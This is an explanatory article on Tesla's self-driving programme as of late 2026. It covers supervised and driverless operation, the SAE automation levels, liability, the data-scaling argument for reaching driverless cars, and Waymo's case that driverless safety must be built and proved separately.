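# Tesla's self-driving programme: fleet mileage, driverless operation and the robotaxi without a steering wheel

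## What Tesla operates and what "unsupervised" means

Tesla, an American electric car maker, uses its own self-driving software in customers' cars and in a ride-hailing service called Robotaxi. Owners can use FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human in the driver's seat watches the road and stays ready to take over. Customers have driven more than 10 billion miles this way. Some Robotaxi cars carry passengers without a human supervisor aboard. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with the Model Y, which Tesla also sells to the public. In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

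Tesla calls driving "unsupervised" when there is no supervisor in the car. People elsewhere may still advise the car or, at times, move it.

### Who drives, and who can intervene

In a customer's car, the customer is the driver even when the software is steering, and must notice problems and act on them. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers in the state, that FSD (Supervised) is a "Level 2" driver-assistance system and that the driver decides whether to engage it. Tesla warns in the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of its owner's manual that drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections.

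The Model Y in the Robotaxi service still has its steering wheel and pedals, but on a driverless trip Tesla's system drives and the driver's seat is empty. Riders can ask the car to pull over, and Tesla's support staff can talk to them through the cabin speakers. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews, staff can also move a stopped car remotely, and after a crash or a police stop the car stays where it is until a Tesla representative acts. Some of these cars have carried a safety monitor, an employee who can stop the car or intervene. Jewiss (2026) reported in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* that Tesla had removed the monitors from some Austin cars earlier in 2026. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared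 to be running without them by August.

A Cybercab rider has even less control, with ways to request a stop but no way to steer or brake. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen, a physical stop button in the ceiling and, for immediate danger, a door lever that triggers a stop in the lane when pulled fully upwards. At motorway speed, even the lever may make the car pull over instead of stopping immediately. The automated system carries out all of these requests, and nobody in the cabin can take over if that system malfunctions.

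The names of these services make them harder to understand. In July 2025 Tesla notified users of its ride app that trips in California use a safety driver with FSD (Supervised), while trips elsewhere are "conducted autonomously", according to Reuters' *Tesla updates robotaxi users about chauffeur-style service in California, Business Insider reports* (2025). Tesla was therefore describing its San Francisco service as supervised and its Austin service as autonomous. Waymo, the rival robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has asked the California commission to stop carriers from calling such supervised services "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla opposed the rule, arguing that existing law already forbids misleading advertising. In Europe, Tesla now sells FSD as Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving'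 name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

### The SAE levels

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for describing automated driving. The standard, better known as J3016, defines six levels that describe how a human and a system divide the work of driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
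|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Shared | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The system controls steering and speed at both Level 2 and Level 4. A customer's Tesla that crosses a city without its driver touching the controls is still operating at Level 2, because the driver has to watch for anything the system might miss. At Level 4, the system must also watch the road and provide the fallback if something goes wrong, and a passenger cannot tell from the ride whether it is fit to do either.

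The four terms the table relies on are easiest to understand through an example. Suppose a car turns a corner and comes to a barrier across the road, with a crew digging behind it.

The *driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as noticing a barrier, braking, signalling and steering into a side street. SAE excludes choosing the destination and route, so finding another way to the airport is navigation and not part of the driving task.

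The *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system. If the maker excluded roadworks, a roadworks barrier marks the edge of the domain. Tesla says the Model Y robotaxi's domain covers all public roads, day and night, in light or moderate rain, fog and snow, but excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads and hurricane-strength wind. The app offers rides only within a much smaller service area. A road crew can telephone Tesla, which then keeps its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet from the closure for about an hour, so that ideally the car never reaches the barrier.

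The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. At Level 2, the driver takes over. At Level 4, the system must handle the problem itself, at least by stopping safely. SAE treats driving and the fallback as separate functions and notes that a system may be able to perform one but not the other. This distinction matters particularly for Tesla because the human provides the fallback in a supervised car, however well the software drives.

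SAE calls the safe stop a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In the example, the car pulls to the kerb short of the barrier and switches on its hazard lights. The definition is loose because it also covers a car that stops in its own lane, which is risky on a fast road. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised the term as ambiguous.

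A Level 4 car may still get help from a distant human. In one of SAE's examples of this remote assistance, a car that cannot find a way round roadworks signals the human, who sends it a new path, and the car drives that path itself. If the human did the steering and braking, it would be remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

Remote assistance also has limits. Tesla told the California commission that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sought confirmation from staff before crossing darkened junctions. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still in traffic lanes and junctions. Tesla added that its own cars in the area completed every ride that day, but those cars had human drivers, so their record is weak evidence of how a driverless Tesla would have managed.

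### Why one system can have two levels

Tesla describes the software in its customers' cars as Level 2 and the system in its robotaxis as Level 4, though both come from the same Full Self-Driving technology. This is consistent with SAE International's J3016 standard, which assigns levels to features rather than to cars or software, so one system can offer features at different levels. A feature's level depends on the maker's design intent, including the role intended for the human. SAE states that no practical test or set of tests could conclusively verify a level.

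The "Level 4" label on a Tesla robotaxi is therefore Tesla's own description of what it set out to build, not the result of an examination. Under SAE's rules, a system designed for Level 4 keeps that label while a test driver sits behind the wheel, so a Model Y can be Level 4 with or without a safety monitor aboard. The label also doesn't imply great sophistication. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their operating domain is so simple.

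The arrangements around the software differ between a customer's Model Y and a robotaxi. The robotaxi has a bounded service area, support staff on call and an extra camera in the front grille. It is also designed to flash its hazard lights rapidly and try to pull over at the nearest safe place if it loses its connection or some of its hardware fails. It is less clear whether the code is identical, and Jewiss noted that Tesla had not confirmed which version of FSD the Cybercab runs.

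Whether the Level 4 claim holds depends partly on what the remote staff do. By SAE's definitions, a system that relies even occasionally on a remote human to perform the fallback is Level 3. In its California filing, Tesla gave reliability in "safety-critical interventions" as one reason for keeping its remote operators in the United States. That phrase raises some doubt about the Level 4 claim but does not refute it, since an intervention may be only advice, and a car that can stop safely on its own can still benefit from help. The cars are meant to pull over if they lose their connection, which suggests a Level 4 design, but their driving record would have to show how reliably they do it.

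California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Tesla relies on this wording to keep its supervised rides outside the commission's autonomous-vehicle programme. But unlike SAE's levels, which depend on what a system's maker intends, the statute depends on what the system is capable of. The exclusion therefore becomes harder to justify as Tesla's robotaxis, which run closely related software, perform better.

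### Who bears liability

The roles SAE defines in J3016 are technical, and state law and the courts decide who pays after a crash. In general, a claim over bad driving is made against the driver. When FSD (Supervised) is engaged, that is first the customer, who had the duty to watch the road, although an injured person may also sue Tesla over a product defect. A driverless car has no human driver to sue, so the natural defendant is the company that built the car, wrote the software and sent the car out. For the robotaxis, Tesla did all three. California's supervised rides fall in between because a human drives, but Tesla is the carrier and trains and audits the drivers.

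Tesla's terms for riders are much the same with or without a human in the driver's seat. Under the *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, passengers accept the ride "as is", and the company limits its total liability for any claim to the fare or $100, whichever is greater. Disputes go to an arbitrator unless the rider opts out within 30 days or chooses small claims court. The terms for the driverless service, in an extract on the technology news site Slashdot, have the same structure, with a cap at the fare or a small fixed sum. Both sets of terms apply only as far as the law permits, and cyclists and other motorists have not agreed to them.

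*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars by adding them to the Robotaxi fleet, within its service zones. This would be a harder case, because a private owner would own a car that carries strangers under Tesla's direction, and the contract between the owner and Tesla would matter a great deal.

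### Cameras and computers

Tesla's system relies on cameras. The Cybercab has eight on the outside: two at the top of the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front wing, one above the grille and one above the rear number plate. Unlike Waymo's cars, it has no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The Model Y robotaxi also uses sound detection to pick up sirens. An onboard computer runs neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. These networks turn the camera images into a model of the surroundings and then into driving decisions.

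Two generations of that computer matter here, the older HW3 and its successor AI4. In early December 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that a hardware bug leaves the HW3 chip with one-eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, when Tesla had intended about a third. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch stored data, and it limits how large a network the car can run quickly enough to drive. Results from an AI4 car therefore do not necessarily apply to an HW3 car, and it is misleading to talk about "the fleet" as if all the cars were the same. Roughly 4 million cars have HW3, according to an Electrek report summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator page *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Tesla has not yet settled what it will do for their owners. In October it skipped a prominent shareholder question about upgrades, according to *Tesla skipped the most important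 shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

### The position in December 2026

Customers' cars still require supervision by a driver, who is responsible for watching the road. Some robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, carry passengers with no one aboard supervising, while the federal safety regulator examines whether the Cybercab meets the rules for new cars. The significance of this depends partly on how much can be learned about the safety of a driverless car from supervised miles, or from the far fewer unsupervised ones. It also depends on what Tesla demonstrates by removing the steering wheel, beyond its own confidence, and on how far its announced dates can be trusted, given what it later deployed.

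## The case that fleet data leads to driverless cars

Most driving is repetitive, and a network that can follow a lane, stop at lights and give way to pedestrians will handle nearly all of it. Tesla attributes the remaining failures to situations that are each very rare but together happen all the time, such as a car spinning out ahead, a flooded lane or geese sitting in the road. Engineers call these the long tail. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), warned that a system can drive safely for a year and then have a single failure that stops the whole programme.

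Rare situations are hard to stage because the road layout and the speed and position of every vehicle would have to be right. A company has to wait for them to happen, and a bigger fleet meets them sooner. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles. A test fleet driving a million miles a month would meet it about once a year. Tesla's customers, who were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised) in spring 2026, would meet it about three times a day, on different roads and in different light. Tesla can also draw on its manually driven US fleet, which it puts at more than three million cars covering over 30 billion miles a year.

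According to this argument, a network that has learned from enough of these situations will eventually need no supervisor. Elluswamy showed a clip of an empty robotaxi swerving round cyclists who had fallen into its path, then returning to its lane. He credited this to training one large network on the fleet's data. The clip is relevant because nobody was in the car to help, but Tesla chose it, and one success is weak evidence of how often the cars fail in similar situations.

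### How a clip becomes a software update

Tesla cannot keep all the driving its cars record. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) described refining "500 years of driving", probably about a day's worth for the whole fleet, down to the part useful for training. Software in the car can check for a condition that an engineer has specified, or run a small neural network that detects one type of scene. It can also compare what the driving network predicted with what happened next. If the network predicted that the car ahead would carry on, but that car braked hard, the clip is probably worth keeping. None of this requires FSD to be engaged, and the rare scenes that Elluswamy showed at this point in the talk came from people driving manually.

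A driver's takeover while FSD is engaged is another useful signal. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the software passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, the driver intervened, and the clip became a test for later versions. But takeovers are an imperfect label for mistakes, because drivers also intervene out of impatience or caution, and a mistake that the driver lets pass may go unrecorded.

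Tesla uses the selected clips to train an *end-to-end* network, which takes in camera images and puts out driving commands. Elluswamy roughly estimated that seven five-megapixel cameras recording for 30 seconds, together with the car's speed, route and other inputs, produce about two billion tokens, the small units in which a network handles data. The network has to reduce these to about two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration commands. With so much input, it can easily learn from a coincidence and, for example, brake because tree branches are swaying. Varied clips help because a coincidence that holds on one road will fail on another.

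Tesla's software used to have separate modules for perception and planning. Elluswamy said these were easier to debug but lost information where one module passed its results to the next. They also required engineers to write down judgements that people make without thinking. For example, a driver may cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle if the view is clear, but it is hard to write a rule for when that is sensible. An end-to-end network can learn this judgement from examples. Engineers can still have the same network output the position of a traffic light or a description of the scene, and use that to trace a mistake.

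Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of the work. In an *open-loop* test, engineers show the network recorded driving and measure how closely its planned path matches the human's. In a *closed-loop* test, the network drives, usually in simulation, so each small error affects what it faces next. Elluswamy warns that a network trained on a lot of human driving can do very well in open-loop tests and still drive badly.

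For closed-loop testing, Tesla trained a second network on the same kind of recordings. Given the past scene and an action, it generates the next view from all eight cameras. Engineers run it in a loop with the driving network. They can replay an old failure with new software, or alter an ordinary motorway scene so that a neighbouring car cuts in. This is a sensible way to test events that are too dangerous to stage, but the simulator learned from the same fleet, so it may be least realistic in situations the fleet has rarely recorded.

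Elluswamy's talks give enough detail to reconstruct how the whole process would handle a road closure, though he did not follow a single one from start to finish. Suppose a crew has closed a street with a row of cones, leaving a gap just wide enough for a car. A customer's Tesla approaches on FSD (Supervised) and begins to steer through the gap. The driver takes over and turns round, and the car uploads a clip of the encounter.

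One clip will not teach the network much, so engineers use the fleet to find similar scenes. They might gather clips of closures at night, in rain and on narrow roads, including some in which human drivers found a way round. They train the network on some of these clips and keep others for testing. They can also have the new network generate a description of the scene. In Elluswamy's blocked-road example, the description included the conclusion that the car could not go straight on and needed a different route. If the description is correct but the car still heads for the gap, the fault is in how the network acts on what it has recognised.

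The engineers then replay the original takeover in simulation and try variations, perhaps with the cones moved or a lorry in the way. They also rerun their collection of older failures, because a fix for one problem can cause another. Once the new version reaches customers, takeovers at other closures show whether the fix worked. Elluswamy did not say how many clips such a fix needs, how long it takes or what score a version must reach before release, so outsiders can see that the method is reasonable but not how fast it removes failures.

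### The 6-billion and 10-billion-mile figures

Elon Musk has given two mileage targets for different things. The first is in Tesla's 2016 strategy document, *Master Plan, Part Deux*, where Musk (2016) wrote that "worldwide regulatory approval will require something on the order of 6 billion miles", or 10 billion kilometres. He expected approval to come well after the software was already "far better than the average human driver", so the figure was a forecast of what regulators would want, not of how much data a network needs. Tesla's fleet was then adding just over 3 million miles a day, a rate at which 6 billion would have taken about five and a half years.

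Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reported that Musk later repeated the estimate, again for regulatory approval. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) treats the second target as a "moved goalpost" because Musk had earlier considered 6 billion enough. That is not quite fair, since the 6 billion estimate was for regulatory approval and the second target was not.

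The second target dates from January 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA had just announced that it would supply self-driving technology to carmakers, and Tesla's supporters replied that NVIDIA was far behind on real-world training. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Musk wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" before a car can safely drive itself unsupervised, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Tesla had reported nearly 6 billion FSD miles by the end of September 2025, so it could reach the target within months, while a new competitor would look years behind.

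Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) mileage passed 10 billion miles in early May. *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese motoring site Sina Auto (新浪汽车), dates the reading on Tesla's safety page to 4 May. The car news site Carscoops gave the total as 10.03 billion miles, with more than 3.7 billion of them in cities and about 29 million being added each day. The daily figure had roughly doubled since the start of the year.

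Tesla's latest total, given in early November, is more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17.1 billion miles) of assisted driving worldwide, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). The label "assisted driving" is ambiguous, so Tesla may not have counted the same thing as in May. But the increase since May, about 38 million miles a day, is consistent with an earlier estimate. In July, Jin (2026), in *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают*, citing the Tesla investor Sawyer Merritt, put FSD use at about 13.7 billion miles a year, or about 37.5 million a day.

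Customers' cars did not change in any particular way when the fleet's total passed 10 billion miles. Lambert reported that in October, when the fleet was well past that target, Tesla was promising unsupervised driving in those cars for the following year. This is consistent with Musk's wording, because he called the mileage necessary but did not claim it would be enough. Neither he nor Tesla offered a calculation to support the number. Such a calculation would need at least a target failure rate and a curve showing how Tesla's failures fall as its data grows.

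### What a mile is worth as training data

Total mileage is a poor measure of what a network has learned, even as a rough guide. Elluswamy said that a random sample of the fleet's data would be mostly "boring highway driving". Other developers' data is similar. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classified more than 8,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings and found that the car was keeping its lane in 91.8 per cent of the data, turning in 5.2 per cent and changing lanes in 3 per cent.

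The counter also measures the wrong data. It includes billions of miles from which Tesla kept nothing, and it leaves out manual driving, which supplies some of the most useful clips. If every recorded mile counted, Tesla's manually driven US cars alone would reach 10 billion in about four months. The total for uploaded miles would be far smaller, but Tesla does not report it. The counted miles also come from many software versions, so a takeover from two years ago may show a fault that Tesla has since fixed.

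A theoretical paper on machine learning in general helps to explain why unselected data is so inefficient. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats learning as coverage of a long list of patterns, some common and most rare. It assumes that the training examples arrive at random, as they would from a car that uploaded everything. The error that remains then falls as a power of the number of examples, with the exponent

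(α − 1) / α

where α describes how quickly patterns become rarer down the list. When α is 2, the exponent is one half, and four times the data halves the error. When α is 1.1, the tail is much heavier and the exponent drops to about 0.09. Halving the error would then take roughly 2,000 times the data.

This result supports part of Tesla's argument, because it shows why a company would want a huge fleet and a good way of picking clips from it. But it weakens another part, because a "super long tail" is a reason to expect slow, steady progress with no particular point at which the job is done. Requiring the network to see each pattern several times before learning it would not create such a point either, since the exponent stays the same.

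### Research on scaling

Some of the best evidence for Tesla's general approach comes from its main rival, Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how traffic would move, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Prediction error fell along a power law as they increased computing power, with model size and data growing alongside it. They then adapted the models to drive in simulation, counting a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell in a similar way with bigger models trained on more data.

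The gains became smaller, however. Waymo's researchers got a better fit with

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the computing power used in training and *b* is negative. The last term, *L∞*, is the error that would remain however much computing power they added. They could not tell whether it reflects the real unpredictability of traffic or the limits of their data and of the information they gave the models. Their data covered 5.6 million miles, a distance that Tesla's supervised fleet was driving in under five hours by May 2026. Tesla may therefore be working in a range that Waymo's experiment did not reach, but the experiment cannot show what happens there.

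The NVIDIA researchers found that the returns from more data fell more steeply. They increased the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours and measured the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead. They estimated that another 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. By their fitted curve, no amount of data would improve that model by more than about 7 per cent. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours. Data and model size therefore need to grow together, which matters for Tesla because its cars have fixed computers.

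Naumann and colleagues also let their models drive in simulation, on two motorway routes with little traffic. The distance between failures stopped increasing at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. The models were small and used only data from the current moment, so the result does not predict how Tesla's system would perform. But it confirms Elluswamy's warning that open-loop scores can keep rising after the driving has stopped improving.

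The clearest support for selecting rare clips comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese study by a team that included several researchers at the carmaker Li Auto. The study used about four million clips from more than 30,000 hours of driving. Overall, doubling the number of clips cut the error in the predicted path by about 12 per cent. The researchers then chose two situations that their model handled badly, one of which was merging from a side road onto a main road. Doubling the clips of those situations, while keeping the total constant, improved performance there by 10 to 17 per cent, and quadrupling them improved it by 23 to 33 per cent. In some cases this took only a few hundred extra clips.

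So a small, well-chosen addition improved a weak spot about as much as doubling the entire dataset would on average. This supports Tesla's method but weakens the case for counting total miles. The measurements were open-loop, though. In the same team's simulated driving tests, safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips.

Some evidence also suggests that more data does not automatically teach a network what matters most. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) examined the internal workings of driving models trained on Waymo's public data. For models that imitate human drivers, the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. With more data, these models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Correcting the mistaken predictions inside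 the models made their planned paths safer. A model that learned by trial and error in simulation had far fewer collisions, which suggests that Tesla's simulator could be as valuable as its fleet.

Simulators may need less varied training footage than one would expect. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the car-parts maker Valeo trained models to generate driving video. When they cut the unique footage by 99 per cent, from 5,500 hours to 55, and repeated it more often, the error rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. The error would probably rise more for larger models trained for longer. Rare events also hardly affect an average error, so it is a poor measure of how well the models reproduce them.

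None of these studies found a threshold of data at which performance suddenly improves. The curves flatten, and in places level off. A company could still set its own threshold by choosing an acceptable failure rate and using its curve to work out how much data it needs to reach that rate. Musk may have meant this, but nothing in the published research supports putting the threshold at 10 billion miles.

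### The economic argument

Tesla's case also rests on cost. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts Tesla with most other developers, which he says rely on modular systems with many sensors. Tesla's cars drive with cameras, without lidar or the highly detailed maps that some competitors prepare for each city. If the system works, the company can put it into every car it builds and send it to a new country as a software update. Customers also pay for the cars that collect the data.

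Elluswamy said that by June 2026, 1.3 million cars in North America, Europe, China, South Korea and Australia had the self-driving software. He said that Tesla had "literally zero China data" when it first released the software in China. One of his clips shows a car in China meeting another on a narrow mountain road and reversing a long way until there is room to pass. If that is typical, Tesla does not need to train the software separately for each place. The clip also suggests that a network can handle some situations that were not in its training data, which makes it even harder to say how many miles are enough.

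Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British self-driving company Wayve, makes a similar case to Tesla's against heavy hardware and detailed maps in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Tesla expects the savings to carry over to its ride-hailing service, and Elluswamy predicted that a Cybercab ride would probably cost less than public transport. In 2016 Musk pointed out that most owners use their cars for only 5 to 10 per cent of the day, and proposed that they rent them out through Tesla the rest of the time. Tesla would then need its own cars only in cities where customers' cars could not meet demand.

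Cheap hardware can limit how much a car gains from more data. Waymo's researchers found that model size should grow about one and a half times as fast as the training data to make the best use of computing power. More data will therefore help cars with the older HW3 computer less than those with AI4, which can run larger models. AI4 cars also have two chips that check each other, so one can take over if the other fails. This matters much more when there is no driver.

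So far, the savings have appeared mainly in supervised driving. Tesla has released FSD (Supervised) country by country, with regulators' approval where required, and the same software works on very different roads. Its driverless service has expanded city by city, much more as Waymo's has. In June 2026 it operated in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and Tesla plans to limit unsupervised driving in customers' cars to its Robotaxi zones as well. Waymo argues that driverless safety has to be established separately, however well a supervised system drives, and Tesla's caution about where it removes the driver suggests that the company partly agrees.

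## The case that driverless safety must be built and proved separately

Tesla expects its driver-assistance software to improve until the car no longer needs a driver. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called this kind of plan a "false summit", the climbers' term for a lower peak that looks like the summit from below. Waymo did not mention Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read several of the lessons as a rebuke to the company.

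Waymo argues that a company can safely reach full Level 4 maturity only by testing a purpose-built system on closed courses and then running it without a human in the car. A supervised car never has sole responsibility for the driving, and the person supervising it may resolve awkward situations without noticing. Waymo had made a similar point in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), when its driverless mileage already far exceeded the manual driving it had once relied on for training.

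Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. The safety standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with a long head start, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

### The ten lessons

About half of Waymo's lessons describe methods that Tesla also uses in some form. Waymo has replaced many small, specialised networks with a few large ones because the small ones became too hard to maintain. It relies on closed-loop simulation, and an automated "critic" searches real and simulated driving for mistakes that engineers can use to retrain the system. Waymo also uses vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. These models are too slow to steer the car, so a faster network drives and uses their output as guidance.

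The other five lessons are more contentious. They concern combining cameras with lidar and radar, using detailed maps, checking the network's plans independently, having a formal process for deciding when a system is ready, and gaining experience without a human aboard.

Waymo treats its maps as a kind of memory that helps the car when its view of the road is poor and leaves the onboard computer free to process whatever is new, such as a detour. Waymo also says the maps allow it to offer driverless rides from the first day of a service. But it has to map each city and keep the maps up to date, which is work that Tesla wants to avoid.

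### Replacing the human as backup

If the power steering fails as an ordinary car enters a bend, the driver can feel the fault and turn the wheel by force. A driverless car has to detect the fault, keep enough control to follow the road and find somewhere to stop. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo prepares for such failures.

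Waymo's cars have duplicate steering and braking actuators, the devices that carry out the computer's commands. The company asked for these because it considered the failure rates of single systems too high for driverless use. The power supply also has a backup, and if the main computer fails, another can bring the car to a safe stop. The car's response depends on the fault and the traffic. With a minor fault it may drive to a side street and park, but after a total failure the low-level computers apply the brakes.

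Duplication works well because two independent parts rarely fail together. Suppose a steering actuator fails once in 100,000 hours of driving, its backup is equally reliable, and the car needs one minute to stop. The chance that the backup fails during that minute is about one in 6 million, so the car would lose all steering in this way about once in 600 billion hours. The calculation doesn't hold if one cause, such as a dead battery, can disable both actuators. It also doesn't hold if the backup has already failed unnoticed, so the car needs to monitor its backups.

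Tesla has taken some of the same steps, including pairing the chips in its AI4 computer and programming the robotaxi to pull over after certain faults. But supervised miles do little to test these measures, because a customer who feels the steering fail will take over.

A supervising driver also deals with problems that have little to do with steering. The driver may notice a flat tyre, shut a door that a passenger left open or wave another car through a blocked junction. A driverless service needs a sensor, a procedure or a remote employee to handle each of these.

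### What lidar and radar add

Eight cameras give a car some protection if one breaks, but much less against fog, which affects them all at once. Lidar and radar help because they work differently from cameras.

A lidar laser pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. The car measures this distance directly, even in the dark, whereas with cameras it has to infer the distance from images. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust much better than light does. The change in their frequency when they return also shows how fast an object is approaching.

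NHTSA, the US safety regulator, has investigated crashes in which Teslas using FSD met glare, fog and similar conditions. If low sun blinds the forward cameras just as a lorry stops ahead, lidar can still detect a solid surface 40 metres away, and radar can show that the car is closing on it quickly. But heavy rain and fog weaken lidar too, radar gives a coarse picture, and neither can detect the colour of a traffic light.

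Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo's models could see far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. Axios reported no figures, however, and Waymo is the company with the most invested in lidar. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports a broader claim by Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, that "weak sensing" limits a system's safety long before the system becomes much better than a human driver.

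### Checking what the network decides

Thirumalai also said that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service. In Waymo's cars, a network proposes a path and a separate system checks it against physical limits and traffic law. If the path would risk a collision, the checking system is supposed to block it. To make this check possible, Waymo's main model explicitly lists the objects and road features around the car, alongside the internal representations that end-to-end networks use.

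The check may be less independent than it sounds, because the same model also supplies signals for it. If the model misses a pedestrian entirely, the check may too. It could still stop the car from acting on a bad plan. Tesla's engineers can also have their network describe a scene, but using that description to trace a mistake afterwards does not prevent the mistake on the road.

In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, Philip Koopman, an engineer long at Carnegie Mellon University, considers lidar less important than how a company builds and checks its software. In his example, a car with an end-to-end system stops at a scene with a pedestrian, a red light and another vehicle. Testers cannot tell which of these made it stop, or whether it reacted to something irrelevant, such as a missing manhole cover. With a modular system, they can test pedestrian detection separately. Koopman therefore expects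 an end-to-end system to need far more data for both training and validation.

Koopman also explains why rare failures matter. Human drivers have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would come up 100 times over that distance, and if the software handled it fatally just once, this hazard alone would match the entire human fatality rate. A company can avoid some hazards by restricting where and when its cars drive, which Koopman saw as an advantage of Tesla's rivals.

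Outsiders can test software that they cannot inspect. Liu, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan proposed two such tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The first resembles a driving test, in which the car faces set situations at several levels of difficulty and fails if it has a single collision. The second puts the car in simulated traffic where dangerous events are much more common than usual, then corrects for this. If the simulator makes an event 1,000 times as common, for example, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

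The researchers used the simulated traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate they gave for human drivers. They also tested a Tesla running an older version of FSD in two situations on a track, and it passed both. The track test was meant only to show that the method was practical, so it is little evidence about Tesla's safety. But the method weakens Waymo's claim that nobody can trust a black box, because enough outside testing could show that a system is safe even if nobody can explain its decisions.

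Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90 per cent of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer that looks only for unusual situations could therefore miss failures in ordinary driving.

### The safety case

Whatever the design, somebody has to decide when the car is ready, and Waymo wants companies to justify that decision with a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for a taxi on quiet streets in Phoenix would not cover the same taxi on a snowy motorway. The definition comes from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write.

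*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo makes the safety case for its driverless service. The main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk, and Waymo breaks this claim down by the source of the hazard. Hazards can come from the car's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), its driving (such as getting too close to other road users) or the running of the service (such as an intruder gaining access to a car). For each type, Waymo sets measurable targets, called *acceptance criteria*, and gathers evidence that the car meets them.

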